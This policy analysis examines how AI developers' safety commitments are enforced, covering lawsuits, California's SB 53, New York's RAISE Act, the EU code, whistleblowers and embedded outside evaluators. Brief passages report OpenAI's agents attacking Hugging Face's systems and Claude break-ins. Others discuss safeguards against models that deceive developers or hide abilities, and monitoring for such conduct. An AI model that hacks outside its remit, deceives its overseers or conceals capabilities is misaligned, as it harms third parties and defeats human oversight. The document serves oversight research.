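On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for about two hours, a nine-member jury found unanimously that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) and Fortune (2026). The Free Press Journal gives the time limits as three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The jurors answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form, which The Decoder (2026) reproduced, so they did not decide who was right. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge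 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict at once and said she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

Musk filed the federal case in August 2024, so his trust claim was late if he knew, or should have known, about the breach before August 2021. By then OpenAI had publicly announced its capped-profit company and Microsoft's first $1 billion investment. A donor who objects to a gradual change can sue too early or too late. If Musk had sued in 2019, OpenAI could have replied that the nonprofit still controlled everything and that he had lost nothing yet. By 2024 he had much more to complain about, but the jury found that he had waited too long.

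Musk said he would appeal. The judge suggested this would be difficult, because when he should have known is a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. He also can't normally appeal until the whole case ends, so on 19 May he asked for an early final judgment on the claims he had lost. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language account that covers events up to 10 August, reports that the judge had not granted the request and that Musk had not yet filed a notice of appeal.

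The claims still before the court concern competition. Musk and xAI allege that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out rivals by discouraging OpenAI's investors from funding them and through Microsoft's exclusive rights to license OpenAI's technology and supply its computing power. In June the judge doubted these claims, citing "fierce competition" in AI, but asked for fuller arguments. On 1 July she appointed a mediator to try to settle the entire dispute, including OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk. Musk could therefore give up his appeal in a settlement. As a private plaintiff, he does not have to consider whether the public wants an answer on OpenAI's charitable promises.

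### California's SB 53

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, the state can hold a large developer to its own safety framework. The developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk or whether it is following the framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. When it releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It can redact trade secrets and sensitive security details if it explains why and keeps the full text for five years.

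An analysis for the California Legislature described this as a "very light-touch approach" and much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends the approach. It argues that companies have most of the expertise and that a state that writes detailed rules too early may get stuck with bad ones, so the state should let companies design their safeguards and then check their claims. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former Anthropic trustee who co-wrote the report, now works for Anthropic.

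The first public accusation of a breach came within six weeks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes a complaint by the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in its framework. At that level, the framework called for safeguards against a model that deceives its developer or hides its abilities, and the Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

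OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and it believed this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. It admitted that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and had relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the original text was clear. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

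OpenAI could have avoided most of this argument by amending its framework before the release and giving a reason. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, complained about "how low the floor SB 53 sets is", since a company may choose its own plan and change it as needed. The law also gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, because one that promises "appropriate" safeguards is much harder to violate than one that lists them.

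The timing rules also appear to let a developer change its framework before telling the public. It could amend the framework on 1 March, release a model on 2 March that the old version would have stopped, and publish the amendment with its reasons on 31 March. The safety report released with the model would give outsiders some clues in the meantime. The 30-day rule covers only a "material modification", and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law does not define this term.

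A company that scales back its commitments must still cover all ten subjects on the state's list in its framework. But it can describe a weak approach to any of them, and the law does not require any particular safeguard or forbid a release.

A promise may also be unenforceable because of the document it appears in. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the California law and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Two months later it removed the pause commitment from the policy, which the Attorney General probably could not have enforced except by showing that the company had made false statements about it.

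The incident-reporting rules in California's first AI safety law did not cover the most serious failure so far. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But state officials said the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face fell below the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

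This is less surprising given the definition, under which loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage, excluding any fall in a company's share price. A model that deceives its developer to escape its controls can also qualify, but only if this materially increased catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, said Newsom should have accepted the earlier one.

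### Ordinary consumer law

State officials turned to older laws after the attack. On 3 August 2026, 15 attorneys general wrote to Altman that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They told the company to preserve its records and demanded that it stop testing models on advanced hacking until it could do so safely. The letter could not force OpenAI to stop testing, but destroying the records could have led to penalties in a later case. Bonta's suit in November also relied on older laws, those on public nuisance and unfair competition.

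Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to ChatGPT's users. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) lists claims of product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices, and reports that the state wants civil penalties and a court order. In its complaint, the state compares the safety statements on OpenAI's website with what happened to users, according to PPC Land.

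A deception claim can cover promises that SB 53 does not, including a sentence on a website. The state generally has to show that a company told consumers something likely to mislead them about a point that mattered. It does not have to show that there was a mass-casualty event or a published framework. However, a company that openly withdraws a promise is no longer misleading anyone about it, so deception laws do little to stop a developer from publicly weakening its commitments.

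### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the act uses California's language on safety frameworks and its thresholds for which companies are covered. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of California's 15 days. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and private citizens cannot sue.

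The legislature had passed a tougher bill in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeated violations. The governor negotiated changes, and the New York State Senate's final *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed and replaced the earlier article. New York therefore exchanged a standard that companies could not have edited for one based on each company's own text.

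A large developer that is privately held will have to tell a new state office who owns 5% or more of it, and who has owned that much in the past five years. The office can also write more reporting rules, so it could require more than California does without the state passing a new law.

Illinois enacted a similar law in mid-2026, according to KPMG. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) welcomes the three states' approach, arguing that AI changes too fast for detailed rules. The federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. California is nevertheless considering more regulation, and in November it published recommendations for safety standards and continuing oversight of developers. Varona (2026) describes them in *Newsom Pitches Calif.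 As AI Safety Leader With Framework*.

### The European code

Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, whether or not they have promised to do so. A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show compliance by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

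Signatories write their own frameworks, as in California, and may update them, but they must send each new version to the EU's AI Office within five business days. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that EU disclosures go to regulators, while California's go to the public. A European official may therefore be the first to learn of a weakened safeguard, but outsiders depend on that official to act.

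The code also limits how far a company can weaken its safety policy by amending it. A signatory must set criteria for acceptable risk and go ahead with a model only if it meets them. Reporting a high risk and releasing the model anyway, as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allows, would be hard to reconcile with that rule, unless Anthropic's criteria treated the risk as acceptable because rivals' models already posed it. Companies choose their own criteria, so they can still loosen their commitments, but the AI Office can ask whether the criteria satisfy the Act.

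The European Commission has had the power to fine these developers for only four months, since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission must show that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently. For Anthropic, 3% of revenue would be about $138 million for 2025 and $510 million for the third quarter of 2026 alone. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which could cost the company more than the fine.

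Much of the world has no comparable enforcer. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents.

### Which promises each enforcer can reach

| Who can act | Promise | What they must show | What they can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholders of a public benefit corporation with 2% of its shares, or $2 million of stock if it is listed | The purpose in its certificate | The directors were uninformed or conflicted, or no sensible person would have approved the decision | Mainly a court order |
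| Buyers of listed stock | Factual statements about safety in a prospectus or report | The statement was misleading and they lost money; for later reports, also knowledge or recklessness | Damages |
| Donors | A specific purpose attached to their gift | The gift created a trust, the charity broke it, and they sued in time | Repayment or a court order |
| Companies that signed a contract | Its terms | A breach | Damages or a court order, unless they agree to drop the term |
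| The attorneys general of Delaware and California | OpenAI's undertakings to them | A breach | A court order |
| California's Attorney General, under SB 53 | The framework now in force, and statements about it | The company broke it or misled the public | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's Attorney General, from 2027 | The framework now in force, and statements about it | The company broke it or misled the public | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
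| State attorneys general, under consumer law | Safety claims made to consumers | The claim was likely to mislead | Penalties and a court order |
| The European Commission | Duties in the AI Act, including those the code spells out | An intentional or negligent breach | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and limits on the model |
| People a model might harm | None of these promises directly | An actual injury, under ordinary negligence or product law | Damages for the injury |

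## Checks without legal force: staff, outside evaluators and public scrutiny

People with no legal claim against a developer can still find out that it has broken a promise, and object. Employees are usually the first to know. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had been trying to keep former employees quiet by threatening to take away their shares.

### What staff can say, and to whom

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the promise, could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had stopped trusting the company to handle AGI responsibly, refused to sign, although he estimated that the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

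Altman said he had not known about the threat and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that let OpenAI take back shares. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI was releasing former staff from the promise. Altman later said the company had removed both clauses, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. That July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its departure agreements had contained non-disparagement terms and said it would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns.

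OpenAI gave way quickly because the terms were bad for recruitment and it gave up almost nothing by dropping them. Another complaint that spring achieved less. In 2023, OpenAI had promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control far more capable AI. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned and said the team had struggled to get computing power. By August, OpenAI had disbanded the team. Altman reaffirmed the 20% figure that month, but for safety work across the whole company, which is a much easier target to meet.

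In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked developers not to punish risk-related criticism, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with directors, regulators and an independent body, and to protect staff who went public after other routes had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough because it protects reports of illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them involved no illegal conduct.

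California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and brief their directors on the reports every quarter. The law protects disclosures to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists. The European Union's whistleblower directive, which also covers breaches of the AI Act, protects people who go public in some cases, such as when officials fail to act on a report.

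The California list also leaves out independent evaluators, and that gap soon mattered. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and feared searches of their personal phones. Whoever is right, other employees will probably be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

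Staff can also protest openly. Google let a drone-footage contract with the Pentagon lapse after its employees protested in 2018. When Hegseth threatened Anthropic in February 2026, several hundred Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their own companies to hold to Anthropic's two limits on military use. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics hardware at OpenAI, resigned over its Pentagon deal, which OpenAI amended but kept.

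Employees' shares make them an unreliable check. In November 2023 OpenAI's staff defeated the board by threatening to leave, and they could do the same to executives who abandoned the company's mission. But employees who own shares lose money if the company slows down. An Anthropic employee with 50,000 shares had stock worth about $4.2 million at the offer price and gained roughly $1.6 million more on the first day of trading. A long delay to a model could wipe out that gain. The employees most willing to bear the loss are also the most likely to resign, which gets attention once but leaves fewer objectors inside. At Anthropic, they also give up their Class E votes if they go to a competitor.

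### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei called for slower AI development after researchers had left Anthropic and voiced fears about where the technology was heading. He also promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with staff-like access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes him saying that their role includes verifying "adherence to safety practices and commitments". Altman quickly made a similar pledge. At the end of the month, Anthropic and OpenAI joined Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business in a voluntary White House accord that included working with an outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

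Both developers then tried to limit what the evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight* reports that they were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, mainly because they feared leaking trade secrets. Anthropic had softened its position by 8 October, and a week later it announced its terms with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named METR and the research groups Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

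The details below come mostly from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
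| Access | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected alignment tests |
| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with employees it has not approved | OpenAI decides on any further access |
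| What the company can cut from a report | Information in narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator can say about the cuts | Whether they were justified | How they affect its conclusions | What access OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions |

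METR's task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

These terms give OpenAI a good deal of control. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may report a refusal to confirm. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read employees' Slack messages. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replies that the field has no standards yet and that it expects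 to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

### Who pays, and who can stop it

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn assessment but used Claude for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Transluce also takes no fee, but OpenAI covers its computing costs. Anthropic does pay the consultancy Accenture, another of its evaluators, though it has said pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025, and evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded assessor should have no other significant business with the developer, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

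Outside evaluators can depend on AI companies for more than money. Gyges points out that METR shares a research centre with some AI company staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has there. Anthropic compares the scheme to bank regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but a bank cannot remove its examiners. OpenAI's pilots are temporary, and although it intends to arrange a longer Transluce assessment in early 2027, the two organisations have not settled the details.

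Ending such an arrangement would hurt a developer, since the departing evaluator would presumably make it public. A developer can weaken the arrangement less visibly by giving assessors too little time. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let in three outside researchers, two of them from METR, for six days in all. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

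### What the evaluators have found so far

Outside review has already led to changes in at least one company document. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of models automating research, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

METR's assessment of 5 November was more consequential. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about 15 interviews. They estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

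Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers learned this only because METR was free to tell them, and they still could not check the reasoning. The agreement's categories for redaction were narrow, but they covered the evidence central to the argument. This overlap is hard to avoid, because the details of computing power and training that a rival would most like to see also show how fast a developer is progressing.

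Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, thinks it shows that Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). In its prospectus, Anthropic says only that it might "imminently" reach the threshold. If Cotra is right, an outsider has identified something the public could not see. Anthropic could still carry on, because its policy requires a delay at that threshold only in narrow circumstances.

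Apollo's pilot ran into trouble within three weeks. In early December its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI was limiting the assessment to part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the plan, that the training run was the company's largest of its kind, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that neither side named a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so it is hard to tell who is being unreasonable. Nightingale's researchers expect Apollo to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

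### Models or contracts?

To tell whether a partner had influenced a safety decision, an evaluator would need access to more than models. OpenAI's list of what it shares, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, ranges from source code and training data to talks with researchers and engineers. The list does not include Amazon's investment agreement, and the talks would not include the people who negotiate with Amazon. Mowshowitz observes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

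METR may be better placed at Anthropic, because partnership contracts are not among the three exclusions that Reuters lists, and METR may publish its views on the company's practices. But it has the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, who may have no reason to read a supplier's terms. METR could discover that Anthropic had cut a test from ten days to four and never learn that a payment depended on the release. A developer could close much of this gap by having its lawyers certify, with each major model, that no contract ties money to the release date.

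Even an evaluator who has the contracts needs a promise precise enough to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature given the state of the science, since companies rarely make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify. An assessor can establish whether a developer ran a promised test, but whether its safeguards were "appropriate" is a matter of opinion, and the developer may disagree.

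### Noticing an edit

A few groups compare companies' published documents with earlier versions. The Midas Project, which made the first complaint under SB 53, tracks changes to AI companies' policies. METR keeps a collection of developers' safety frameworks, and Open Terms Archive records successive versions of online services' terms. Journalists and volunteers do much of the remaining comparison.

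In March 2025 the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed a page about its 2023 White House commitments from its website. Anthropic told TechCrunch it still stood by the commitments and would add a section showing where its work matched them. Scrutiny had less effect in January 2024, when The Intercept found that OpenAI had deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy. OpenAI defended the change and kept it.

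Other edits take longer to surface. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its ASL-4 safeguards by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released its first model under ASL-3 protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that Anthropic had removed the promise. A company spokesperson called the 2023 version outdated and cited a revision from October 2024, seven months earlier. The main version history did not mention the removal, but a marked-up file linked from the same page did. Anthropic later added that its current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise also covered tests to warn of those thresholds, and Anthropic did not restore that part.

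Customers have the most leverage, but they do not always use it for safety. Their objections to Anthropic's 30-day data rule led the company to loosen a safeguard against misuse.

### Exposure and reversal

In most cases where a developer gave way, the concession did little harm to its business. OpenAI could release former staff from a gagging clause, and Anthropic could add a section to a website, without delaying a model or losing a sale. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic also walked back a letter to Congress that had blamed break-ins by Claude on a misconfigured test and not on misaligned goals. When Nathan Calvin of Encode published a list of the company's retreats, including the end of the pause commitment, Amodei replied at length, which most chief executives would not do, and pointed to decisions that had hurt the company, such as the clash with the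 Pentagon. Anthropic did not restore the pause commitment.

Exposure has had more effect when it reached someone with legal power. Bonta sued OpenAI after Hugging Face made the attack on its systems public, and his complaint now covers about 80 incidents. Transluce's arrangement with OpenAI provides a similar route. OpenAI can cut material from the public report, but the complete version goes to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. If Transluce cannot settle an access dispute with its OpenAI contact, it can escalate it to the company's executives and the committee, and if that is not enough, raise its concerns with the committee directly.
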